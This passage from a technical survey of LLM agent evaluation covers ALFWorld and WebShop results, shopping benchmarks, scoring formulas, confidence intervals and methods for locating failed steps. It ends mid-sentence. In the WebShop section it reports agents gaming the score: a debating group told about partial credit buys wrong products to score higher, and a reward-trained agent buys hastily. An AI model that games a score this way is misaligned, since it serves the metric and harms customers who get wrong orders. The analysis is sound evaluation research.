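Restricting the agent to valid commands still left two thirds of the tasks unsolved, which is the clearest evidence that an agent needs more than a list of allowed actions. In VirtualHome, where the longest successful plan had eight actions instead of 30, restricting the model to valid actions was enough for 98.5% of tasks.

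The full method also worked with much smaller models, solving 90.3% of the ALFWorld tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model and 97.8% with a 9-billion-parameter one. The 27-billion-parameter model solved only 26.9% when it chose each action directly from the images. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because its planner doesn't have to interpret the instruction. It receives the goal as a logical formula from the benchmark's data, and someone had to write the rules of the household beforehand.

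The remaining failures are mainly errors of perception. Across the three model sizes, 4.5% of the ALFWorld tasks failed because the agent's record of the room was wrong or incomplete, and only 1.0% because the plan didn't reach the goal. Typically, the model overlooks an object, such as a fork that blends into the tabletop. Restricting the commands can't prevent this, and it even removes one way to recover. An ordinary agent could guess that there is a fork and try to pick it up, but this one can't write a command for an object that isn't in its record.

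## Finding and buying a product that meets every constraint

A shopping agent rarely has trouble writing a valid command, because a WebShop page offers only a search box or a set of buttons. But the shop accepts any purchase, even one in the wrong size, without a warning such as "Nothing happens." The agent therefore has to check every constraint itself before it clicks to buy.

### One purchase from search to checkout

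In the WebShop paper, Yao and colleagues include an example of a purchase by a human expert, who had to find white blackout shades 66 inches wide and 66 inches high that are easy to install.

| Step | What the shopper does | What the shopper has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Write a query | Searches for white shades, with both measurements in inches | The conditions that the query leaves out, such as easy installation |
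| Scan the results | Opens one of the products | Which other results looked promising |
| Read the details | Goes back to the search page | Why this product was unsuitable |
| Reword the query | Searches for "66 x 66 blackout shades" | Which wording has already failed |
| Compare | Opens a different product | The best candidate so far and its price |
| Choose options | Selects the size, then the white cordless version | Every option in the instruction |
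| Buy | Clicks "Buy" | The whole instruction |

The shopper reworded the query because product pages often use symbols instead of the word "inches", and WebShop's search engine only matches words. If an agent searches for the full text of an instruction, the intended product is among the first ten results nearly a third of the time. More than half the time, it isn't among the 50 results the shop displays.

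Memory matters most when comparing products, because each page replaces the one before it. Another shopper, looking for a hand-painted pillow cover, examined several products, returned to the one they had opened first, and bought it after 17 actions. A ReAct agent may still have the earlier pages in its transcript, but it has to find the relevant price or size among several long product descriptions.

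Clicking "Buy" ends the attempt, and WebShop has no command for canceling or returning an order. Real shops usually accept returns, though a return takes time and sometimes costs money.

### How WebShop scores the purchase

Suppose an instruction requires $n_{\text{att}}$ attributes and $n_{\text{opt}}$ options, and the purchase has $m_{\text{att}}$ of those attributes and $m_{\text{opt}}$ of those options. Let $m_{\text{price}}$ be 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. In this notation, the reward that Yao and colleagues define is

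$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + m_{\text{price}}}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}.$$

The fraction is the share of constraints that the purchase meets. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is 1 for the right kind of product and falls to 0.5, 0.1 or 0 for the wrong kind. Without it, an agent could earn points for buying butter instead of plant-based meat if both were GMO-free and came in packs of two.

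For the black-and-blue sneaker mentioned earlier, the scoring program checks two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the color) and the limit of 90 dollars. Suppose the agent finds the right sneaker for 80 dollars but forgets to select the color:

$$r = 1 \cdot \frac{2 + 0 + 1}{2 + 1 + 1} = 0.75.$$

This purchase earns 75 of 100 points but counts as a failure. An agent that missed one such option every time would average 75 points and have a success rate of 0%.

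The formula gives every constraint the same weight, so shoes in the wrong size lose as many points as shoes in the wrong color. A price one dollar over the limit also loses as many points as a price a thousand dollars over.

If $p$ is the share of successful attempts and $f$ is the average score of the failed ones, then

$$\text{average score} = 100p + (1-p)f.$$

An agent can therefore raise its average score by failing less badly, even if it doesn't succeed more often. In *ARLArena*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several agents in WebShop. Some were groups of agents that debated and voted, apparently running on OpenAI's o3. The last column in the table below follows from the other two.

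| Shopper | Average score | Success rate | Average score of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule from 2022: buy the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.6 | 12.5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.6 | 26.6% | 0 |
| Debating group | 34.7 | 22.7% | 15.5 |
| Debating group, told to finish early and accept partial credit | 61.5 | 28.5% | 46.2 |

GPT-5.2 succeeded almost three times as often as the fixed rule, but its average score was much lower. All its failed attempts scored zero, most likely because it didn't buy anything in them. Telling the debating group about partial credit added 27 points to its score but only six percentage points to its success rate. The main effect was that the group bought the wrong product in attempts where it would otherwise have bought nothing, and many customers would rather have no order than a wrong one.

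Unfinished attempts may also help explain why later studies didn't reproduce the 40% success rate that ReAct reached in 2022. An evaluator should therefore report how often the agent bought nothing, alongside the score and the success rate.

### Buying too soon

Yao and colleagues trained an agent to imitate human shoppers and then trained it further to maximize its reward. The further training cut the number of pages it visited per purchase from 9.4 to fewer than five, while human experts visited 11.3. The agent met more of the attributes and price limits, but its score for options fell from 45.2 to 38.9. On the blackout shades task, it searched once, opened one product and bought it without selecting a size or color, for a reward of 0.2.

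Agents also trailed human experts most on options, by 28 points. The price limit was much easier to meet. In a test with 100 instructions on the real Amazon site, where the researchers simulated the final purchase, the hasty agent always stayed within the limit but earned only 47% of the points for options.

Choosing a product was a bigger problem for these agents than searching for one. To compare the two, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that could see the hidden scoring data. It tried every search result with every combination of options and bought the best one. When it used the instruction as its query, it succeeded 85.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the fixed rule with the same query. The results usually don't include the intended product, so the program must often have found another one that qualified.

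They were small models from 2022 and didn't use ReAct, but newer language models also settle for a product too soon. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) includes an attempt by GPT-4.1 to find men's sandals in size EU 43 and the color "twist", with a plain pattern, a casual style and a flash-sale discount. The agent is ReAct-style, so it writes its reasoning and then calls a tool.

The agent searched for "men's sandals", limited the results to flash sales and read the details of the ten products on the first page. None came in the requested color, "twist". The agent noted that this wasn't a standard color and recommended a black pair as a neutral alternative. The shop did have suitable sandals in "twist", but the agent never searched for that word or looked at the second page.

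The mistake is easy to spot in the transcript because the agent wrote down the missing color before recommending the sandals. A scaffold could treat such a thought as a reason to search again. Not every task needs a second search, though, since human experts used only one query in about three quarters of their WebShop purchases.

### Cycling between pages

Other agents keep looking and never decide on a product. To study this, Wang and colleagues drew diagrams showing how often each action followed another in successful and failed WebShop attempts. They compared GPT-4o, without extra training, with a small Qwen model they had trained on the shop by trial and error. Both agents are ReAct-style, because the prompt tells the model to reason first and then choose one action from a list.

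In many of its failed attempts, GPT-4o pressed "next" over and over and rarely opened a product page. In others, it alternated between opening a product and going back, apparently rechecking products it had already seen.

GPT-4o's prompt included a long history of its actions and observations, so the problem probably wasn't missing information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent couldn't make good use of a long, unorganized history, and that some instructions may have been ambiguous or contradictory. They don't test these explanations or report how many attempts followed each pattern.

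After training, the Qwen agent paged through results less, opened more products and tried to buy sooner. Its remaining failures involved going back too often and buying products that didn't meet every constraint. Training seems to have replaced some endless searches with hasty purchases, although the agent also succeeded far more often than GPT-4o.

In the same analysis of ALFWorld, most attempts began with walking and looking around. Successful agents then opened, took and used objects, and checked what they were carrying. Failed agents often kept walking. Like agents that page endlessly in the shop, they explored without acting on what they had found.

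Counting failed commands won't detect these cycles, since every click works. But WebShop shows only five pages of results per search, so pressing "next" a fifth time can't reveal anything new. Returning to a product is harder to judge because comparing products often requires it. A program could allow one return visit and flag any later visit in which the agent neither selects an option nor buys.

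Wang and colleagues recommend a short record of visited products and confirmed constraints, though they didn't test one. For the sneaker, it could look like this:

| Constraint | What the agent has found | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Waterproof | The description confirms it | Nothing |
| Soft sole | No mention so far | Open the page with further details |
| Black and blue | The option exists but isn't selected | Select it |
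| Under 90 dollars | The price is 80 dollars | Check again after selecting the color |

The scaffold could block the "Buy" button until the agent has evidence for every row. It would also need a rule for products whose descriptions don't mention a constraint, or the agent might search forever. The StateAct experiments described earlier give this idea some support because agents did best in WebShop when they wrote down the current page and their selected options.

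### When the shop is wrong

Some WebShop failures come from errors in its data. Yao and colleagues created the hidden attributes by using a program to find two-word phrases characteristic of each product category. They removed the unreadable ones by hand and assigned the rest to products. A product can therefore have a feature that is missing from its hidden attributes. If the customer wants something lightweight and the seller calls it "easy carry", the agent may lose points for choosing a suitable product.

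The researchers manually rescored 100 purchases by average workers and 100 by experts, giving credit for synonyms. The average workers' score rose only from 74.9 to 76.3, while the experts' rose from 81.5 to 89.9. This widened the gap between the groups from 6.6 points to 13.6, so strict automatic matching can understate the difference between careful and careless shoppers.

Some options also make the task too easy. A code such as "d17(dedicated right, back)" can identify a product by itself, so an agent can find it without understanding the rest of the request.

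*Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment* proposes a scoring formula that recognizes synonyms. It also identifies customer reviews, similar products and answers to common questions as the missing content that would help human shoppers most. In October 2026, however, Yu, Chen and colleagues still used the original shop to test a new training method in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*.

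### What newer benchmarks add

WebShop asks for one product and puts every requirement in the instruction. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test more complicated requests:

- ShoppingBench includes tasks in which the agent must find several products in one shop or use a voucher to stay within a budget.
- Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepShop*, send agents to live shopping sites with requests that involve search filters and sorting.
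- Du, Li and Zhang (2026), in *EComAgentBench*, place some requirements in a customer profile and reveal others only if the agent asks.
- Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench*, ask for sets of products that work together, with coupons, delivery fees and a budget.
- Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RealWorldShop*, use a simulated customer who reveals and changes requirements during a conversation.

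Four of them report these results for models without extra training:

| Benchmark | Agent design | Best model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShoppingBench | ReAct-style: reasoning before each tool call | GPT-4.1 | 48.2% |
| EComAgentBench | ReAct-style: a written thought before each tool call | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% |
| ComboShoppingBench | Tool calls, with the model's built-in reasoning on or off | GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 61.2% |
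| RealWorldShop | Conversation with tools | GPT-5 | 71% |

The rates aren't comparable, because each benchmark defines success differently. In ComboShoppingBench, for example, the agent must also explain its purchase well and report every price correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 with its reasoning off chose suitable products in 76.6% of tasks and passed the coupon and budget checks in 75.9%. Its success rate was 11.3%, mainly because only 19.6% of its explanations passed.

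DeepShop's requests average 62 tokens, compared with 18 in WebShop, and the agent must satisfy every part. GPT-4o with Google Search, which couldn't operate the shopping sites, succeeded in 7.3% of tasks. Lyu and colleagues found that agents that could click through the sites still struggled with filters and sorting. An agent can check the brand on a product page, but to establish that a product is the cheapest with at least 500 reviews, it has to sort the results or compare all the candidates.

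These benchmarks have data problems too. One EComAgentBench customer wants a wireless charger for the "2-COIN operating system", a meaningless value copied from the catalog. A ShoppingBench task asks for a textbook on the subject that the mathematician Kunihiko Kodaira studied when he entered university in 1922. Kodaira was seven that year. GPT-4.1 recommended a mathematics book, and the benchmark counted this as an error because the expected subject was physics.

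### Meeting most requirements but not all

In EComAgentBench, GPT-5.4 met the largest share of individual requirements, 81.0%, but solved only 47.0% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 met 76.6% of the requirements and solved 57.1% of the tasks.

The two models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 averaged 7 searches per task and nearly always recommended a product. Opus averaged 17 searches and ran out of steps in 15.4% of tasks, which counted as failures. When Opus recommended a product, it was right about 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4.

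Raising the limit of 100 tool calls would probably not help much, and agents that are still undecided after 75 calls need a better way to choose a product. Du and colleagues found that calls 76 to 100 added only 0.57 percentage points to the average model's success rate.

GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the opening request, but only about 70% of those in the profile or available by asking. Nearly every model read the profile, so they mostly struggled to use the information in it. They also struggled with requirements that the request only hinted at. Across the seven models, average success fell from 51.8% in tasks with at most one such requirement to 27.2% in tasks with three or more.

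But more requirements didn't always make these tasks harder. The models solved 34.8% of the tasks with eight or nine requirements and 43.4% of those with at least 11. In 95.5% of correct answers, the agent found the exact product that the task was built around, so the extra details may have helped agents identify it.

### Baskets, budgets and coupons

When the customer needs several products, extra requirements make success less likely. Li and colleagues use an average of 10.65 criteria to judge whether a basket suits the request. Agents failed about 5% of the criteria in the simplest tasks and 7% in the most complex. If errors were independent, an agent that failed 5% of criteria would satisfy a ten-criterion request only about 60% of the time.

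The most common failures involved relations between products. For example, an agent can choose a processor and a motherboard that don't fit together, although each looks right on its own page. Errors in quantity were the next most common. The agent therefore needs to check each product when choosing it and the whole basket before finishing. Li and colleagues note that even WebMall, an earlier benchmark with several shops, covers baskets only partly and doesn't test budgets or coupons.

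In ShoppingBench, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 59.6% of tasks with one product but only 30.4% of those with a voucher and a budget. Its average product match in the voucher tasks was still 72.8%, so it often found nearly the right products. Wang and colleagues examined 60 of GPT-4.1's failures across all task types and found that missing or mismatched attributes were the most common cause. In other failures, the agent broke a shop or budget constraint or left out a product. In one case, it had to find four knitting supplies in the same shop but stopped after three.

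Written reasoning helped agents handle vouchers and budgets, but they did better without it when they only had to find one product. In every type of task, agents that opened product details more often tended to succeed more. This is only a correlation, but opening the details takes little effort, so it may be worth encouraging.

Reasoning made an even larger difference in ComboShoppingBench, where each task offers five or six coupons and some of them can't be combined. GPT-5.5 scored as follows:

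| Check | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Products suit the request | 64.9% | 83.8% |
| Best combination of coupons | 39.2% | 94.2% |
| Final price fits the budget | 61.9% | 86.3% |
| Overall success | 14.4% | 61.2% |

Qwen3.6-27B was an exception, as its success rate fell from 12.4% to 5.2% with reasoning on. It used the calculator only 1.19 times per task instead of 4.21 and made more arithmetic errors. With so few coupons, a program can compare every permitted combination, so a builder doesn't have to leave this calculation to the model.

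### When the customer changes the request

A record of constraints can also go out of date. In one RealWorldShop scenario, the customer wants something useful for a small kitchen, then mentions the limited space, rejects a large appliance and changes the budget. If the agent adds the new budget to its notes without removing the old one, the notes contain two conflicting limits.

Yang and colleagues had a language model grade the conversations on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5 scored 1.62 for understanding what the customer needed at each turn, but 1.23 for keeping track of the conversation and 1.09 for updating constraints. All the other models they tested also did worse over the whole conversation than in individual replies.

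Tracking was especially poor when the simulated customer gave up. The tracking score averaged 0.98 in the other conversations but 0.23 in these, while the score for asking clarifying questions fell only from 1.43 to 1.25. The agents usually asked reasonable questions but then lost track of the answers.

Yang and colleagues built an agent that keeps an explicit record of the customer's current requirements. It also follows rules for when to ask, search or recommend, and it checks its recommendations against the catalog and the latest constraints. It succeeded in 82% of conversations, compared with 71% for GPT-5. The comparison covers all these features together, so the record may account for only part of the gain.

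## Measuring an agent and locating the step that failed

If the test is fair, a success rate can show whether giving an agent a goal stack or a record of constraints helped. If the agent still fails, its builder has to examine the trajectories to find the step that needs fixing.

### Setting up a fair test

To test one change, an evaluator should keep everything else the same in both versions of the agent:

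| Keep the same | Details that matter |
|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version, sampling settings, built-in reasoning on or off |
| Exemplars | Which ones, how many and in what order |
| Command interface | Free text, templates or a list of admissible actions, and how the scaffold handles extra text |
| Visible history | The whole transcript or only the latest steps |
| Step budget | The limit, and whether a thought or a group of commands counts as a step |
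| Tasks | Seen or unseen rooms, which task types, and how many attempts at each |

The prompt and the scaffold can greatly change an agent's score. GPT-4o has scored both zero and 85% on the same household tasks. The score also depends on the number of attempts. Che and colleagues tested a small untrained model with a list of admissible actions. It succeeded in 11.5% of its attempts but solved 56.2% of the tasks at least once in 64 attempts.

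The results should include success by task type, the shares of invalid and repeated commands, tokens per attempt and per solved task, and a likely cause for each failure. Che and colleagues' failure rate combines lines the scaffold can't parse, commands the game doesn't recognize, and commands with unmet preconditions. Counting these separately is better.

### Why published scores can't simply be ranked

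Step limits in ALFWorld vary widely between papers. In PACE, Li and colleagues allow nine decisions, but each can cover up to eight commands. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) allows 20 steps, *My FAULT* (2026) allows 30, *EVOKE* (2026) and *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) allow 50, and Song and Hoehndorf allow 150.

A tight step limit lowers success most on the longest chores. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), successful runs averaged 10.6 steps for cleaning tasks and 21.8 for tasks with two objects, so a limit of 20 would cut off many of the two-object runs. Extra steps stop helping beyond a certain point. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), an agent that had to put several objects away succeeded 51.5% of the time with 30 steps, 60.0% with 50 and 59.4% with 100.

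The word "step" can also be misleading. *ReflexGrad* (2025) reports about 90% success in ALFWorld with 20 steps, and its gains from larger budgets imply about 56% with five. Most ALFWorld tasks take at least six commands even if the agent knows where everything is, so a step in this paper probably covers several commands.

An evaluator can avoid picking a single command limit by running every task with a high one and reporting the share solved within 20, 30, 50 and 100 commands. This works as long as the agent isn't told the limit, because ALFWorld ends a run as soon as the agent succeeds.

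Studies also differ in what the agent can see. The EVOKE agent gets the full history and a list of available actions. The agent in *GraphHCA* (2026) also gets the list, but only the two most recent pairs of observations and actions, so it can't look up which drawers it searched ten steps ago. A record of searched places would probably help the GraphHCA agent more than the EVOKE agent, so the same method could look valuable in one study and useless in another.

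An agent's score also depends on which tasks are included. The 134 unseen and 140 seen tasks contain different mixes of chores, and the seen tasks aren't necessarily easier. The reference expert in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) solved 91% of the unseen tasks and 83% of the seen ones. Li and colleagues left out tasks with two objects, partly because their agent still solved fewer than 10% of them after its initial training. If an agent solves 10% of the unseen two-object tasks and 90% of the other unseen tasks, leaving out the two-object tasks raises its score from 80% to 90%.

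There are also two ways to average the results. My FAULT counts every task equally, while *ECOS* (2026) calculates a success rate for each of the six task types and averages those:

$$\text{macro success} = \frac{100}{6}\sum_{c=1}^{6}\frac{k_c}{n_c},$$

where $k_c$ is the number of solved tasks of type $c$ and $n_c$ the total. MiniMax-M2.7's 94 solved tasks out of 140 give 67.1% if every task counts equally and 70.3% by this formula.

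WebShop scores have similar problems. ECOS and My FAULT both use a catalog of 1,000 products, while the full shop has more than a million. The search engine shows up to 50 results, which is 5% of the smaller catalog, so a suitable product must be much easier to find there.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose an agent solves 85% of 134 tasks. If $p$ is the success rate and $n$ the number of tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

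$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{134}} \approx 0.060.$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate between about 79% and 91%. The margin is wider for success rates near 50%. In Code Owns the Simulation, one agent solved 79 of the 134 games (59%), with an interval from 51% to 67%. The formula fails near 100%, and at exactly 100% it gives a margin of zero. Even a perfect score on 134 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 97%, so MemPlan's 100% is not clearly better than GPT-5.1's 98.5%.

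Results for single task types are much less certain. The agent in the hierarchical reinforcement learning study solved 14 of 17 two-object tasks, or 82.4%. A method suited to small samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 94%.

If two agents each solve about 85% of separate sets of 134 tasks, a difference of less than about 8.5 points could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same tasks is more informative, because an evaluator can then use *McNemar's test*, which looks only at the tasks where the agents had different outcomes. Suppose agent A solves 114 tasks and agent B solves 121:

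- If B solved eight tasks that A failed and A solved one that B failed, equally good agents would produce a split this uneven about 4% of the time.
- If the numbers were 13 and six, the probability would be about 17%.

The success rates are identical in both cases, so published totals aren't enough for this test. Researchers should release the outcome of every task.

Running the same tasks again averages out some of the randomness in the agent's behavior, but 134 tasks run three times don't provide as much information as 402 different tasks. EVOKE accounts for this by resampling whole games, with all of a game's results kept together. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) also resamples games, and calculates the difference between two methods on each game they share. It reports a gain of 29.2 points in unseen rooms, with an interval from 23.4 to 35.1.

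### How errors add up over a long task

If an agent gets each of 30 steps right with a probability of 98%, and any error ruins the task, it succeeds with probability

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55.$$

In ALFWorld, however, many errors only waste a step. Suppose the task needs 30 correct commands, the limit is 32, and the agent can simply continue after a failed command. It can then afford two errors:

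$$\sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{32}{j}\,0.02^{\,j}\;0.98^{\,32-j} \approx 0.97.$$

Two spare steps thus raise the agent's chance of success from 55% to 97%, even though it is no more reliable at each step. The stricter calculation is better suited to actions the agent can't undo, such as buying the wrong product in WebShop.

Both calculations treat errors as independent, but in practice they cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal use and science. In the software runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap may exist because a hard task can produce many errors in one run, so the rates don't show how often one error causes the next.

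Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend heavily on the feedback it gets. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for terminal agents. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to failing tests and detailed error messages, which reveal mistakes the agent overlooked. ALFWorld's message "Nothing happens." gives an agent much less information.

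In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks. Success stayed fairly stable or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. If every error were permanent and independent, each added step would lower success by the same proportion, with no stable stretch at the start. A limit on the number of steps could produce the observed pattern, because the agent can use spare steps to recover from errors until the task itself needs nearly all the steps allowed. This is only one possible explanation, and Wang and colleagues put more weight on failures of planning and memory.

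### Finding the step that caused the failure

A failed run usually contains many mistakes, and most of them don't cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators examined 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, an average of 7.6 per run. The agent later repaired 61.9% of the errors other than the one critical error in each run. Another 6.6% remained but had no effect on later steps.

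*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the *decisive step* by imagining a correction. If $\tau$ is the failed run, let $\mathcal{R}(\tau,t)$ be the run that results from replacing the action at step $t$ with the ideal one and letting the agent continue. The decisive step is then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathcal{R}(\tau,t)\ \text{succeeds}\,\}.$$

Under this definition, bad luck can count as an agent's error. Suppose an agent searches 20 drawers in a sensible order and runs out of steps just before it reaches the egg. Going straight to the right drawer would have been the ideal first action, so step 1 counts as the error, even though the agent could not have known where the egg was. Rahman and colleagues avoid this by counting a step as an error only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.

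ALFWorld always responds to the same commands in the same way, so an evaluator can test a correction by actually making it:

1. Replay the failed run and check that every observation matches the record.
2. Stop at several points and let the same agent continue from each one several times.
3. Find where the success rate drops, for example from four successes in five attempts to none. The action just before the drop is the likely cause.
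4. Replace that action with one that was reasonable given what the agent knew, and let the agent continue several times.
5. Do the same with the original action, and compare the success rates.

The last step is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this effect. If the agent continues $k$ times from each action, and succeeds $S_{\text{new}}$ times after the replacement and $S_{\text{old}}$ times after the original action, the benefit of the correction is

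$$\frac{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}}{k}.$$

They used $k = 5$ attempts for each action. Five attempts are enough for an average over many runs but not for a firm conclusion about a single run, since five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 45%.

Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to repair 62 failed runs in a simulated back office by changing one action in each. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but there were five runs that no model repaired. A failure may have several causes, so correcting one step wouldn't always have saved the run. In Rahman and colleagues' data, about 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake.

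Testing every step of a 50-step run, with five attempts at each, requires 250 continuations. An evaluator can instead start in the middle and keep halving the stretch in which the agent's chance of success drops, which takes about six points and 30 continuations. This can miss the cause if the chance of success falls, recovers and falls again.

Asking a model to read the transcript is cheaper but much less accurate. Qi and colleagues tested this on 100 ALFWorld and 50 WebShop failures from *AgentDebug*. Their own method, which checks whether the agent later repaired each error, identified the same step as human annotators in 26% of runs in each environment. When seven leading models were asked directly to name the step, the best score was 19% in ALFWorld and 32% in WebShop. Models are better at finding the approximate location. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact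 step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time, so a model's guess is a reasonable place to begin a replay.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which always choosing the last step matched the labels in existing collections 67% to 96% of the time, but Rahman and colleagues found that the last step looked correct in about 84% of failed software and terminal runs. The position of the error evidently varies a great deal between collections of failures.

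### Three ways to classify failures

Once evaluators have located the errors, they can group them to see which are most common. Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes using 88 categories in ten families. Wang and colleagues used seven categories for failed runs. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues used three broad categories and linked each type of failure to skills such as tracking state and correcting mistakes.

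| | Hidden failures | Task Mirage | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 6,967 mistakes | Over 3,100 runs | About 10,000 runs |
| Environments | Software and terminal | Web, operating system, database, robot simulator | ALFWorld and three tests of tool use |
| Main categories | Action, planning, reasoning, tools, memory and five others | Environment, instruction, false assumption, planning, forgetting, accumulated errors, limited memory | Action and plan, monitoring, evaluation of the outcome |
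| Main finding | Bad actions are mostly consequences of earlier errors | Planning and memory failures grow with task length | Some failures recur across models and benchmarks |

Only TRACE includes ALFWorld, so the percentages from the other two studies may not apply to household agents.

In the hidden-failure study, two people independently located the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For the software and terminal runs, a language model then categorized every marked mistake and judged whether it was a *root* error or a *cascade*, meaning a consequence of an earlier error. Wang and colleagues had two experts label 40 failed runs, then used a language model to label the rest.

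Both studies measure agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| Study | Who was compared | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden failures | Two people | Whether a run contains a mistake | 0.77 |
| Hidden failures | Two people | Which step is the first mistake | 0.73 |
| Hidden failures | Two models | Family of the mistake | 0.66 |
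| Hidden failures | Two models | Root or cascade | 0.64 |
| Hidden failures | Two models | Exact category | 0.30 |
| Task Mirage | Two people | Category of the failure | 0.61 |
| Task Mirage | A model and one person | Category of the failure | 0.84 |

The two models in the hidden-failure study often disagreed about the exact category, so Rahman and colleagues base their conclusions on the ten families. In the Mirage study, the model agreed with one expert more closely than the two experts agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the model is more reliable than a person, since it may just have matched that expert's habits.

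The studies seem to disagree about how much memory contributes to failure. Rahman and colleagues attribute only 1.2% of mistakes to it, while Wang and colleagues name forgetting as one of the main problems in long tasks. Part of the difference comes from how they define errors. If an agent starts out looking for new products but later buys a refurbished one, the mistake counts as forgetting in the Mirage scheme. In the hidden-failure scheme, it could count as a memory error, or as a planning error because the agent ignored a constraint.

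The studies also count different things. If an agent forgets a constraint and then issues 20 invalid commands, a count of mistakes includes 20 bad actions and one case of forgetting, but a count of runs includes only the forgetting. The difference is large in Rahman and colleagues' data, where bad actions make up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while planning and reasoning errors make up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. Similarly, the count in which most of MiniMax-M2.7's failures were loops of rejected commands describes how the runs ended, not how they first went wrong.

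Researchers also disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Rahman and colleagues found similar patterns of failure with four scaffolds, while Wang and colleagues call for better methods of planning and memory. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks and found that additional scaffolding doesn't consistently improve reliability. They list measurement problems as one of six groups of failures, alongside errors in areas such as tool use and planning. Particular changes, such as correctly reading GPT-4o's replies, can still bring large gains when they fix a problem the agent actually has.

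### One failed run under two schemes

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that had to put two tissue boxes on a coffee table in a version of ALFWorld simulated by a language model. The simulator reported success, but the agent's commands failed when the researchers replayed them in the real game. The last two columns show how each scheme's definitions would most naturally apply.

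| Turn | Command | Simulator's reply | Real reply | Hidden failures | Task Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Put tissue box 2 on the coffee table | The box is on the table | "Nothing happens." | Action: invalid command, root | Environment: undetected failure |
| 19 | Take tissue box 3 from the dresser | The agent has the box | "Nothing happens." | Action: invalid command, cascade | Accumulated errors |

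In the real game, the agent was still holding box 2 at turn 19, so it couldn't take another. Under the hidden-failure scheme, turn 17 is the source of the problem, while under the Mirage scheme the whole run can receive both labels.

Both classifications are a little harsh. At turn 19, all the text the agent had received indicated that its hands were free, so under Rahman and colleagues' rule about the information available to the agent, that command shouldn't count as a mistake. The game didn't support the agent's wording at turn 17, so whether that was the agent's mistake depends on whether the prompt had included the right command.

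The researchers also tried a more accurate simulator, which reported that the command at turn 17 had failed. The agent then recovered, and its commands also worked in the real game. The false reply therefore caused the earlier failure, since the agent could recover from the invalid command once it was reported.

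## Choosing between retries, decomposition, training and a stronger model

Once a builder knows which step fails, they can fix it in several ways that require very different amounts of resources. Retrying adds another attempt, and splitting the task adds model calls. Training takes tens of thousands of practice attempts before the agent does any useful work. A stronger model needs no preparation but costs more per call.

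If each attempt costs $C$ and succeeds with probability $p$, retrying until success costs $C/p$ on average. A cheap model that costs one unit per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs two units per solved task, while a model that costs three units per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time costs about 3.2. Retrying with the cheaper model is the better choice here, but only if failed attempts do no harm, the agent can tell that it has failed, and the next attempt doesn't fail for the same reason.

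### Retrying with a written lesson

*Reflexion* tries to prevent the agent from failing the same way twice. It used a ReAct agent based on GPT-3, with the original exemplars. When the agent got stuck on a household task, a language model wrote down what had gone wrong. The scaffold then reset the game, and the agent retried the task with up to three of these notes in its prompt.

With Reflexion, a ReAct agent writes down lessons from its failed attempts and uses them when it retries. After 12 attempts, it had solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks. An agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points lower, so the lessons helped beyond the effect of repetition.

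Some lessons described a mistake made early in a long attempt. Others helped the agent search a room with many drawers over several attempts. A reset puts everything back in the same place, so a note that a drawer is empty remains true. That part of the gain comes from knowing this particular room and would not carry over to another one.

Success over several attempts isn't comparable with success on the first. If attempts were independent, an agent would succeed at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

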